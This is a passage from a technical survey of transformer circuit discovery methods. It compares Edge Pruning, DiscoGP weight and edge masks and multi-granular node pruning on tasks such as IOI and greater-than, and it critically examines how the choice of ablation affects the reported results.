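The faithful circuits were too large to draw legibly, so the diagrams in the paper show sparser ones. The greater-than diagram has about 75 edges and a divergence of 0.40. The gendered-pronoun diagram has about 70 edges, and its circuit gives the right pronoun only 55% of the time.

### Two circuits with a known answer

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers whose correct circuits were known in advance. They built both with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. The two-layer model calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the three-layer model reverses a list. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

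This is a useful check that the method works, but it does not set Edge Pruning apart, since Miller and colleagues found that three other methods also passed a test of this kind. The list-reversing model also needed some tuning. At first the penalty tended to remove too few edges or too many, and a longer run of 6,000 steps fixed this. Wrong settings are easy to spot when the correct circuit is known, but in a language model researchers have to judge them by the circuit's size and faithfulness alone.

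### The model's mistakes

A circuit can also match a model well on average while missing its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. They took the name with the higher logit as the answer, so a mistake means that the model prefers the repeated name. They then measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For Edge Pruning, they chose the smallest circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's score on validation prompts. These are the results with interchange ablation:

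| Circuit | Size | Average score (model = 1) | Same answer when model is right | Same answer when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Refined attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, three seeds | 256–268 edges | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The Edge Pruning circuits have a nearly perfect average score, but they give the right name on 82% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. With mean ablation, they reproduce even fewer of the model's mistakes, 11.4%. Training on the KL divergence should have discouraged these differences from the model.

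One reason is that mistakes are rare and so contribute little to the average. In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the circuit still failed to reproduce most mistakes when Zhang and colleagues gave them half of the total weight in an ACDC search. The share it reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

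A circuit's size probably also affects how many of the model's mistakes it reproduces. The attribution circuit reproduces the most, but it has about 25 times as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuits, and larger Edge Pruning circuits might do better. Zhang and colleagues also added heads at selected token positions to the hand-made circuit, which raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% with hardly any loss on correct answers. The mistakes therefore depend largely on components that the original circuit leaves out. Someone using a circuit to explain a model's wrong answer should first check that the circuit gives the same answer.

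### A model with nearly four million edges

To see whether Edge Pruning works on a much larger model, Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. It has 1,640 heads and MLP blocks, about ten times as many as GPT-2 small, but nearly 120 times as many edges. They count 3,872,820 edges, excluding those from the embedding.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". One version of the prompt gave the model an instruction, and the other gave it three solved examples, an approach known as few-shot prompting. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to know whether the model evaluates the expression in the same way in both cases. They searched for one circuit with each kind of prompt, then tested both circuits and the edges they share:

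| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

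Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 3 points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. But the instruction circuit answers 10% of the prompts differently from the model. Its accuracy is only 2.75 points lower, so some of the changed answers must be corrections. If the model and the circuits always answer True or False, the instruction circuit reproduces about 80% of the model's mistakes and the few-shot circuit about 69%. Both shares are much higher than those Zhang and colleagues found on IOI, perhaps because mistakes are far more common on this task and so have more influence on the search.

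The 653 shared edges make up 63% of the instruction circuit and 45% of the few-shot circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. A circuit of only the shared edges answers 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly, and each full circuit works fairly well on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. The overlap supports this, but the edges that the circuits do not share are harder to interpret because the researchers searched only once per kind of prompt, so some of the differences may come from the search itself.

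### What a person could learn from a thousand edges

Bhaskar and colleagues studied a small region of the few-shot circuit by hand. In an expression such as "True and False", a head in layer 8 attends from "and" to the token before it. A head in layer 10 attends from "False" back to "and" and reads the first head's output through its value input. The two heads seem to bring both operands and the operator to one position, where the model could compute the result.

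Here the edges show that the second head reads from the first through its values, not its queries or keys. Neither a list of heads nor the attention patterns would have been enough to establish this.

The same pattern appears when the first operand is a longer expression in brackets. Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model predicts the value of the bracketed part, uses the prediction straight away and checks it later, which would let it do several steps in parallel. They have not tested this hypothesis.

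Most of the circuit remains unexplained. "Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" acknowledges that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges and are difficult to interpret fully. It also warns that even a perfectly faithful circuit may misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

The search also took a lot of compute. Each CodeLlama run used 32 H100 GPUs and 600 gigabytes of CPU memory for around 35 hours, or more than 1,100 GPU-hours. A typical run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

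### Narrowing the graph first

To reduce the cost, Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast approximate method before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small. They score every edge by attribution patching, discard the edges with low scores and use the remaining scores to set the starting values of the masks. Edge Pruning then trains the masks as usual. These are the results at about 94% sparsity:

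| Method | Logit difference | KL | Match with hand-made circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.13 | not given | 0.698 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 0.772 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 0.759 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produces circuits of about the same quality. Its first cut has to be lenient, because attribution patching alone drops some of the S-Inhibition heads at high sparsity. These heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and they get low scores individually because they work together. Gu and colleagues set the cutoff low enough to keep all four, and Edge Pruning then kept them too.

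An edge removed in the first step cannot return, so the hybrid could still fail where attribution patching gives important edges a score of zero, as it does for the OR gate. Gu and colleagues had not yet optimised the cutoff and tested only one task on one small model. They also do not report memory use, which is the main obstacle in large models. Removing edges might not free much memory, because a component's output must stay on the list as long as any later component reads it.

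### Two predictions without a shared edge

Researchers have also used Edge Pruning to test whether a model makes two similar predictions in the same way. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on artificial time series. Each series starts with five random numbers, which are multiplied by the same random matrix at every step. A prompt contains segments from several series, each introduced by a label. When a label appears again, the model has to continue that series where it stopped.

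The model has only the label to identify the series when it predicts the first value. When it predicts the second, it can also use the first value, which is usually enough on its own. Daniels and colleagues replaced the label with that of another series, and the model got the first value wrong, but its later predictions hardly changed. It seemed to use the label to predict the first value and the preceding values to predict the rest.

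They then searched for a separate circuit for each prediction. The model outputs numbers instead of token probabilities, so they replaced the KL divergence with the squared error, and they used zero ablation:

| Circuit | Edges | Error on first value | Error on second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| For the first value | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| For the second value | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

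The two circuits share no edges, which Daniels and colleagues take as evidence of two distinct mechanisms. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random circuits of these sizes would usually share no edges either. It would be stronger if repeated searches for the same prediction were known to find the same edges. Each circuit also does far worse on the prediction it was not trained for, which is more persuasive and agrees with the result of switching the labels.

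The circuits may still share components. If a head sends information to one component for the first prediction and to a different one for the second, it belongs to both circuits even though they share none of its edges. The finding is also preliminary, because each circuit's error on its own prediction is five times that of the full model, and the search used a single arrangement of five series without a proper split between training and test data. The model also came from an earlier training run than the one in the label experiments.

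## Weights, heads and edges compared in one experiment

Edge Pruning selects connections and keeps all the weights inside each component, while the masks of Cao and colleagues select weights and keep all the connections. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, trained masks on the weights of GPT-2 small, on its edges, on both at once, and on whole heads and MLP blocks. They named the method DiscoGP and published a revised paper in 2025, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. Because the model and tasks stay the same, the choice of unit is easier to judge here than across separate papers.

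### A mask that is always 0 or 1

Each unit gets one trainable number l. At every training step, DiscoGP draws two random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((l − log(log u₁ / log u₂))/τ),

where τ is a temperature. The noise has the same distribution as in the hard concrete method. DiscoGP then rounds, so the mask m is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network therefore runs with a definite circuit at every step. A hard concrete mask with log α = 0, by contrast, takes a fractional value in about two thirds of draws.

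Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the mask has to be written in a form that still lets l learn:

m = [round(s) − s] + s.

The gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. If s is 0.62, the bracket is 0.38 and the mask is exactly 1, but its gradient is the gradient of s. This is the straight-through estimator, which Csordás and colleagues also used for their weight masks.

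A mask is open with probability sigmoid(l), because s is above 0.5 exactly when l exceeds the noise. This probability is 50% at l = 0 and about 5% at l = −3.

### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity as losses

DiscoGP minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse.

The faithfulness loss is −log p(ŷ), summed over the prompts, where ŷ is the full model's answer and p(ŷ) is the probability the circuit assigns to it. Yu and colleagues prefer this to a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which also penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. The drawback is that the circuit has more freedom to reach the answer by a different method from the full model's.

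The completeness loss concerns the complement, which is the model with the circuit removed. DiscoGP flips every mask, runs the complement on the same prompts and computes

L_complete = −Σ (1/K) · log p̃(y_k),

where the sum runs over the prompts and the K possible answers, and p̃ is the complement's probability. In IOI there are two answers, and the loss is lowest when the complement gives each name 50%. This addresses the OR gate described earlier. A circuit that contains only one of the two inputs leaves the other in the complement, which then still answers correctly and raises the loss. The search can lower it by taking both inputs into the circuit.

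A low completeness loss does not guarantee that the circuit contains everything relevant. If every route to the answer passes through one connection, including that connection in the circuit is enough to make the complement fail.

The sparsity loss is the average of sigmoid(l) over all weights plus its average over all edges. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its heads and MLP blocks but about 32,500 edges, so closing one edge lowers this loss as much as closing about 2,600 weights.

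The 2025 paper introduces the word "sheaf" for a subset of weights and edges that performs the task when everything else is switched off. The term is unrelated to sheaves in mathematics. The paper uses a new word because researchers use "circuit" for several things, and because most circuits in the literature have only had to work with substitute activations in place of the removed parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sheaf" for a subset of edges alone, so its defining property is that it works in isolation.

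### The results on IOI

These are the IOI results with every removed unit set to zero. A node here is an MLP block or the query, key, value or output part of a head. The last column gives the complement's accuracy. Guessing between the two names would score 50%.

| Masks on | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks (2024 only) | 71.05% | 83.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 57.8% |
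| Weights | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 57.5% |
| Edges | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% | 49.9% |
| Weights and edges | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| ACDC | 100% | 28.8% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Attribution patching (2025 only) | 100% | not given | 3.48% | 58.3% | 55.2% |

Both versions of the paper report the same shares of weights and edges and the same accuracies, except for two complement accuracies. The 2024 version gives 50.0% for weight masks and 57.5% for edge masks, and the 2025 version swaps them, so one version probably has them the wrong way round. This matters a little because it affects which of the two circuits looks less complete. The 2025 version also drops the head masks and node counts and adds attribution patching.

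All four kinds of trained mask give almost perfect accuracy on this task, but the circuits differ in size. Edge masks alone keep about 965 edges, and weight masks alone keep about 1.6 million weights. Using both leaves about 660 edges and 1.5 million weights. Combining the masks therefore cuts the number of edges by almost a third but hardly changes the number of weights. Some of the reduction in edges may come from the settings, because edge masks alone could have removed more. Yu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy down to about 1% of edges.

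### Why sparse weights leave the graph whole

A circuit with under 2% of the weights still contains nearly every node. A head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, and it drops out of the graph only if all of them close. At the average density, around 3,700 of them stay open. The sparsity loss doesn't reward emptying a component, so closing a head's last ten weights reduces the loss no more than closing ten weights anywhere else.

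A head with a few thousand weights left still reads the whole residual stream and adds its output to it, so all its edges remain. The resulting diagram of information flow connects almost every component to every later one. The joint masks solve this problem by keeping only 17.3% of the nodes, but the circuit is still hard to read because those nodes contain 1.5 million weights.

However, the 100% in the table for head masks cannot be literally right, because these masks removed 16.1% of the nodes. Yu and colleagues write that head masks eliminate the edges of a masked component. An edge needs both its ends, so if the removed nodes had a typical number of edges, about 70% of the edges would survive. The weight masks emptied 6.4% of the nodes and should have cut roughly 12% of the edges. Yu and colleagues define density as the share of masked units that stay open, so they probably report 100%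 only because the search had no masks on edges. Correcting the figure would not change the ranking, since 70% is still far above 3%.

The head masks removed only 16% of the nodes but 29% of the weights. One MLP block has as many weights as 24 heads, so the search must have removed about four of the 12 MLP blocks. The edge masks kept all 12, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the MLP blocks matter for IOI and that earlier studies neglected them. But the head masks reached 99.2% accuracy without about four of the blocks, which suggests that not every block is needed.

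### Grammar and facts

Unlike IOI, the other tasks are hard enough to show differences in accuracy. The 2025 paper includes six tests from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In the reflexive tests, the model has to predict "herself" rather than "himself" or "themselves". In the noun tests, it has to predict a noun that agrees with "this" or "those", such as "sketch" after "Raymond is selling this".

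| Test | Edge masks | Weight masks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive, gender | 88.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Reflexive, number | 87.9% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Noun | 83.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Irregular noun | 67.1% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Noun after adjective | 50.3% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 56.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Edge masks do much worse here, and on two tests they score close to chance, although they keep 7% and 13% of the edges. These results may not be strong evidence for finer units, because in 2024 edge masks scored 95.5% on the reflexive tests with 2.87% of the edges, only a point below weight masks. The 2025 comparison cites the program that Bhaskar and colleagues released, which normally trains with substitute activations rather than zeros. If it kept that setting, the low scores reflect a mismatch between training and testing. On IOI, however, the 2024 and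 2025 versions report the same accuracy and the same share of edges kept for edge masks, so it is unclear which search produced which row.

Weight masks also have about 2,600 times as many choices as edge masks, and masks on single weights can build a skill that the network lacked. Neither version of the paper checks for this by testing DiscoGP on a random network. The factual questions offer an indirect check. The 2025 paper reports accuracy on training and test prompts for 12 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries. Average accuracy falls from 92% on training prompts to 73% on test prompts with weight masks, from 90% to 72% with edge masks, and from 93% to 78% with joint masks. If weight masks scored well by memorising, their accuracy should drop much more than that of edge masks, but it drops only about one point more.

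The paper attributes the drops to how the model stores facts. Different facts may depend on different neurons, so a circuit trained on some capitals can lose parts the model needs for other capitals.

### Shared edges and shared weights

Yu and colleagues also measured how much the circuits for different grammar tasks overlap. The percentages are the units in both circuits divided by the units in at least one:

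| Tasks | Edges shared | Weights shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive gender and noun | 14.86% (251) | 2.69% (8,020) |
| Reflexive number and noun | 16.19% (277) | 1.12% (14,816) |
| Reflexive number and reflexive gender | 18.32% (266) | 0.91% (17,693) |
| Noun and irregular noun | 21.07% (317) | 4.72% (69,364) |
| Noun and noun after adjective | 18.46% (332) | 4.96% (74,782) |
| Noun and irregular noun after adjective | 18.24% (323) | 6.06% (96,727) |

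The two reflexive tasks use similar sentences but depend on different facts about a name, its gender in one and its number in the other. Their circuits share many edges but hardly any weights. Yu and colleagues conjecture that weights store information while edges guide it through the model. Tasks with similar sentences would then use similar edges, even if they need different knowledge and therefore different weights.

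The raw percentages exaggerate the contrast, because sparse masks over 85 million weights would rarely overlap by chance. Two random masks the size of those for nouns and irregular nouns would share about 7,000 weights, and the real masks share ten times as many. The edge overlap for these tasks is about 12 times the chance level, so relative to chance, they share weights almost as strongly as edges. This fits the conjecture, since both tasks require knowing whether a noun is singular. For the two reflexive tasks, the edge overlap is again about 12 times chance, but the weight overlap is less than twice chance.

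The weight figures for the reflexive tasks are inconsistent. By the published counts and percentages, the gender and noun circuits together contain about 0.3 million weights, and the number and noun circuits about 1.3 million. The gender and number circuits should then contain at most 1.6 million together, but their own row implies 1.9 million. The key comparison therefore depends on doubtful numbers. It would also help to know how much the circuits from two searches for the same task overlap, because if weight masks vary more from run to run than edge masks do, a low weight overlap between tasks may be weak evidence about what weights store.

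The 2025 version also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. The merged circuits scored between 80% and 100% on the six grammar tests. The lowest score was on the reflexive number test, where accuracy fell from 100% to 80% after its circuit was merged with the one for irregular nouns.

### What "neuron-level" means here

The 2025 paper describes DiscoGP as working at the level of neurons, but DiscoGP masks individual weights inside each head and MLP block rather than whole neurons. A neuron drops out only if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are removed. Each MLP neuron has 768 incoming weights, of which about 14 remain on average at a density of 1.8%, so many neurons probably stay in the circuit with only a small part of their original input.

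The authors' findings at this level concern components larger than single neurons. In the circuits for factual questions, they count the remaining weights by layer and find far more in MLP blocks than in attention heads, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, edges from MLP blocks to attention heads outnumber those from heads to MLP blocks. They see this as support for a two-stage account in which early MLP blocks retrieve a fact and later heads move it to the position where the model produces the answer.

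The pattern fits that account, but part of it would appear even if the account were wrong. MLP blocks contain twice as many weights as the attention heads. In the top layer, each of the heads' 36 inputs can connect to any of the 11 earlier MLP blocks, which makes 396 possible MLP-to-attention edges. Only 144 attention-to-MLP edges are possible there, one from each head to the MLP block. A random selection of edges in the upper layers would therefore also favor MLP-to-attention connections. The share of each type's possible edges that was selected would be a better test than the raw counts the paper reports.

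### The dispute over zero ablation

ACDC scores 51.6% in the IOI table, barely above the 50% expected by chance, though its circuits do well in other studies. Those studies replace each removed edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt, whereas DiscoGP replaces it with zero. DiscoGP treats a circuit that cannot work by itself as not worth finding for most purposes.

They mainly argue that substitute activations leak information. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector each edge carries on the normal prompt and its replacement (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). On IOI, the similarity was 0.996 for interchange ablation and 0.943 for mean ablation, compared with 0.597 for a completely different sentence. On this view, an edge "removed" by interchange ablation still delivers almost everything it did before.

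Despite the similarity of 0.996, the corrupted prompt does not leak the answer. A third name replaces the second "John", so nothing in that run reveals which of the two earlier names the sentence should avoid. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so every vector before the changed name is identical in both runs. If the average similarity covers all positions, these identical vectors alone push it towards 1. The replacement also preserves the sentence frame, so a circuit tested this way explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it produces one of them at all.

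*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero ablation to leave a component in a neutral state, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. When many inputs are set to zero, later components receive vectors unlike any in training, so a failure may reflect the unusual input rather than a missing part of the mechanism. Yu and colleagues reject this objection because they consider complete removal the strictest test.

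Success under zero ablation can be misleading too. Chen and colleagues searched the edges that many IOI circuits share for the smallest set that still works, and found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. The edges run from the embedding to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and from that head to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so it attends to all positions equally. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. A likely explanation, which Chen and colleagues do not test, is that the head now lowers each name's score once for every time the name occurs, so the repeated name ends up with a lower score than the other name. That would solve the task, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues traced in the intact model.

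Head circuits can show a similar effect. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested circuits of heads in Llama models on several languages. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a control group of heads with near-zero scores did better in isolation than the circuit on several of these languages. Yet removing the control heads from the model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper concludes that a good score under zero ablation may come from redundancy or from the absence of heads that interfere.

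### What the dispute means for comparing units

ACDC fails mostly because the search and the test use different ablations. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with interchange ablation, it kept 353 edges on average and scored 90.75%. With zero ablation and the same threshold, it kept 2,195 edges and scored 87.5%. ACDC can therefore find circuits that work in isolation, but they are about six times as large. The difference is smaller for trained edge masks. With similar task losses, Edge Pruning needed about 320 edges for 98.65% under interchange ablation, while DiscoGP used about 990 for 99.95% under zero ablation. DiscoGP's completeness loss may account for some of the extra edges.

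Many of the extra components in the larger circuits may help keep activations in a normal range. Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP keeps more heads in the lower layers than the hand-made IOI circuit, and they infer that the hand-made circuit missed essential parts. But under interchange ablation, those heads would still supply the sentence frame even when left out of the circuit, so each circuit could be correct for the test used to find it.

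A weight has the same value on every prompt, so a corrupted prompt provides no different value to replace it with. Anyone who wants to compare weights, heads and edges with a single kind of ablation therefore has to use zero ablation, which is a good practical reason for DiscoGP's approach.

A node circuit keeps more connections than an edge circuit, so comparing them can be unfair even when both are tested with the same kind of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to find circuits for copying a sequence of words in Pythia models, then tested each circuit twice, once with only the selected edges and once with every outgoing edge from the nodes where those edges start. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. According to the paper, this more lenient test makes a circuit look more faithful than its selected edges are. A node circuit's high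 score may therefore be due largely to connections that no search selected.

Circuits with more edges removed also seem more sensitive to the kind of ablation. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), two circuits for the docstring task selected with interchange ablation scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a third scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under a different kind of ablation generally kept most of the graph. The kind of ablation also affects which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that do well under interchange ablation lose much of their advantage under zero ablation.

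The 2025 DiscoGP paper includes one test with mean ablation, in which joint masks again reach 100% on IOI, with 2.14% of the weights and 2.49% of the edges. The test's comparison with ACDC is unusable because ACDC's accuracy and edge share are the same as in the zero-ablation results for IOI, while its KL divergence and complement accuracy match those from a grammar test.

### The same masks on speech models

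Yu and colleagues left out the random-network test, but a later study of speech includes it. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that turn recorded speech into vectors. These models have no output for the tasks, so Wei and colleagues froze them and added a one-layer classifier. For comparison, they trained the same kind of masks on models with random weights. These are accuracies on test recordings:

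| Model and task | Full model | Weight masks | Joint masks | Joint masks, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, vowels | 79.8% | 84.9% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| HuBERT, consonants | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| HuBERT, keywords | 97.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| HuBERT, fake speech | 95% | 93% | 96% | 89% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | 55.3% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, consonants | 48.1% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
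| Wav2Vec 2.0, keywords | 89.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, fake speech | 92% | 89% | 88.7% | 89% |

Across all the tasks, the joint circuits keep 0.6% to 7.6% of the weights and 0.3% to 7% of the edges. Wei and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect what the models learned in training, because masks on random models usually perform clearly worse.

Masks can also raise a random network's accuracy far above chance. Guessing among 15 vowels would score about 7%, but masks on random networks reach 74% to 77%. For Wav2Vec 2.0, this is far better than the trained model does with an ordinary classifier. On 24 consonants, masks on random networks reach 57%. Using trained models instead adds 22 to 24 points on consonants but only about 12 on vowels. On fake speech, Wav2Vec 2.0 gains nothing from its training. Roughly nine in ten recordings in that collection are fake, so a circuit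 could score about 89% by always answering "fake".

On vowels in Wav2Vec 2.0, the circuit scores 30 points higher than the full model, so it cannot simply be the part of the model that already did the task. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training the masks adapts the model in a way that resembles fine-tuning. When they replaced the classifier with a fixed random one, accuracy hardly changed, so most of the learning must happen in the masks. These results justify some caution about weight masks in GPT-2 as well, although GPT-2 could already do IOI before masking.

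Adding edge masks to weight masks made little difference to accuracy on average. Over six tasks and two models, accuracy rose in six cases and fell in six, by at most 4.3 points. The edge masks still remove at least 93% of the connections, leaving a much simpler graph.

To save memory, Wei and colleagues also let the queries, keys and values read only from the current and previous layers. Accuracy on consonants fell from 79.4% to 71.3% in HuBERT but rose from 81.2% to 83.6% in Wav2Vec 2.0. When they restricted the MLP blocks as well, accuracy fell to 8.3% in HuBERT and 35.7% in Wav2Vec 2.0. They explain this by saying that heads route information while MLP blocks store it. Another explanation is that MLP blocks with full access can pass early information on to the heads, so the heads need their own long connections only when the MLP blocks lose theirs.

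## Masks on blocks, heads and neurons at once

DiscoGP masked single weights inside heads and MLP blocks, and its IOI circuit still contained 1.5 million weights. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) chose neurons as a unit between weights and whole heads or blocks. They returned to masking nodes rather than edges, with nodes ranging from all the attention heads of a layer together down to single neurons. They published new experiments in a 2026 revision, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. The figures below come from the revision unless labelled December.

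### Six levels of mask

In GPT-2 small, the masks cover six levels:

| Level | What one mask covers | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block | All 12 heads of a layer | 12 |
| MLP block | One MLP block | 12 |
| Attention head | One head | 144 |
| Attention neuron | One of a head's 64 output channels | 9,216 |
| MLP hidden neuron | One of the 3,072 intermediate values | 36,864 |
| MLP output neuron | One of the 768 numbers the block adds to the residual stream | 9,216 |

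These add up to 55,464. Haider and colleagues give 55,465 and do not explain the extra one.

Only the hidden neurons are neurons in the narrow sense. An output neuron is one coordinate of the block's output and depends on all 3,072 hidden neurons. The published counts show that attention neurons are channels inside heads, since no layer keeps more than 64 of them per surviving head. So a third of the masks cover coordinates of a head's or a block's output.

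Each node has a hard concrete mask that blends its clean and corrupted values. Corruption accumulates from node to node, as in Edge Pruning, but every component that reads a node's output receives the same blend.

Masks at different levels multiply. Suppose a head contributes c on the clean run and c′ on the corrupted run, its own mask is m, and the mask of its attention block is M. The two mixing steps give

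M · [m c + (1 − m) c′] + (1 − M) · c′ = Mm · c + (1 − Mm) · c′.

Closing a block's mask shuts off every head in it, whatever the heads' own masks are. After training, Haider and colleagues also close all masks inside a removed block. This does not change what the circuit computes, but each removed MLP block adds 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 output neurons to the total counted as removed.

The December version keeps a unit if its mask has more than a 50% probability of being nonzero. With the constants of Louizos and colleagues, this rule rounds a final mask value of 0.1 up to 1. A node that mostly passed on its corrupted value during training can therefore pass on only its clean value in the finished circuit.

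### The sparsity pressure on each level

If every open mask added the same amount to the penalty, the 24 block masks would hardly affect it. Haider and colleagues therefore scale each level's penalty to between 0 and 1. If they do this by averaging over the level's masks, closing one of the 12 MLP block masks counts as much as closing 3,072 of the 36,864 hidden neuron masks.

In December they also gave each level its own coefficient: 5.0 for hidden neurons, 3.0 for heads, 1.5 for each of the other two kinds of neuron, 0.2 for attention blocks and 0.1 for MLP blocks. They kept the block coefficients low so the search would not remove large units too readily. Closing an MLP block's mask then counted only as much as closing about 61 hidden neurons.

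The revision weights all levels equally, which makes the reward for closing a block about 50 times larger than before, relative to the reward for closing a neuron. It has a single coefficient for overall sparsity, set between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and task.

### Results on GPT-2 small

These are the shares of each unit that Edge Pruning and the six-level masks removed:

| Task | Method | Heads | MLP blocks | MLP hidden neurons | Edges |
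|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43.05% | 0% | 0% | 94.77% |
| | Six-level masks | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 93.73% |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.22% | 0% | 0% | 98.88% |
| | Six-level masks | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 94.69% |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 75.00% | 0% | 0% | 98.75% |
| | Six-level masks | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.21% |

On IOI, the two circuits have similar accuracy, but the node circuit matches the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.466 against 0.169 for Edge Pruning. If the full model were certain of the right name, the node circuit would give that name a probability of about 63%, and the Edge Pruning circuit about 84%. On greater-than, the December node circuit was more faithful, with a divergence of 0.006 against 0.039.

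The claim that Edge Pruning removed 75% of heads on the greater-than task is doubtful. The same paper's layer-by-layer listing shows 74 surviving heads, so only 49% were removed.

### What an edge search gets credit for

An edge search counts as removing a component only if it removes every edge connected to that component. A head that keeps one of its 400 edges counts as fully kept. Edge Pruning also masks components, but its target is a number of edges.

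Edge Pruning's zeros for neurons mean even less, because it has no masks inside an MLP block and can remove a neuron only by removing the whole block. Haider and colleagues write that many neurons deemed important by coarse methods are irrelevant, but an edge search doesn't rate individual neurons. Under interchange ablation, "irrelevant" also covers necessary neurons whose values are the same on both prompts.

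*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* claims in its abstract to remove 33.34% more MLPs and 59.8% more neurons in the least favourable setting. These figures match percentage-point gaps with DiscoGP. The node masks removed 50% of MLP blocks on greater-than, compared with 16.66% for DiscoGP, and 59.9% of MLP output neurons on IOI, compared with 0.1%. DiscoGP has a similar problem to Edge Pruning, because a neuron with a few weights left still counts as kept.

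Haider and colleagues partly answer the objection by converting their circuits to edges, counting every edge between two surviving components. The published IOI circuit keeps 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks. Under Conmy and colleagues' convention, these have 2,066 of the model's 32,923 edges, or 6.3%, which matches the reported figure.

Measured this way, Edge Pruning's circuits are smaller on two of the three tasks. On gendered pronouns, the node circuit has nearly five times as many edges. So the six-level search finds fewer components and Edge Pruning usually finds fewer edges, as expected from what each method penalises.

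The gap in heads also depends on the edge target, and a slightly stricter target closes most of it. In December, Edge Pruning's IOI circuit had 96.16% of the edges removed and kept only 41 heads, a 72% reduction. Its divergence was 0.360, still lower than the revised node circuit's 0.466.

### What the smaller masks add

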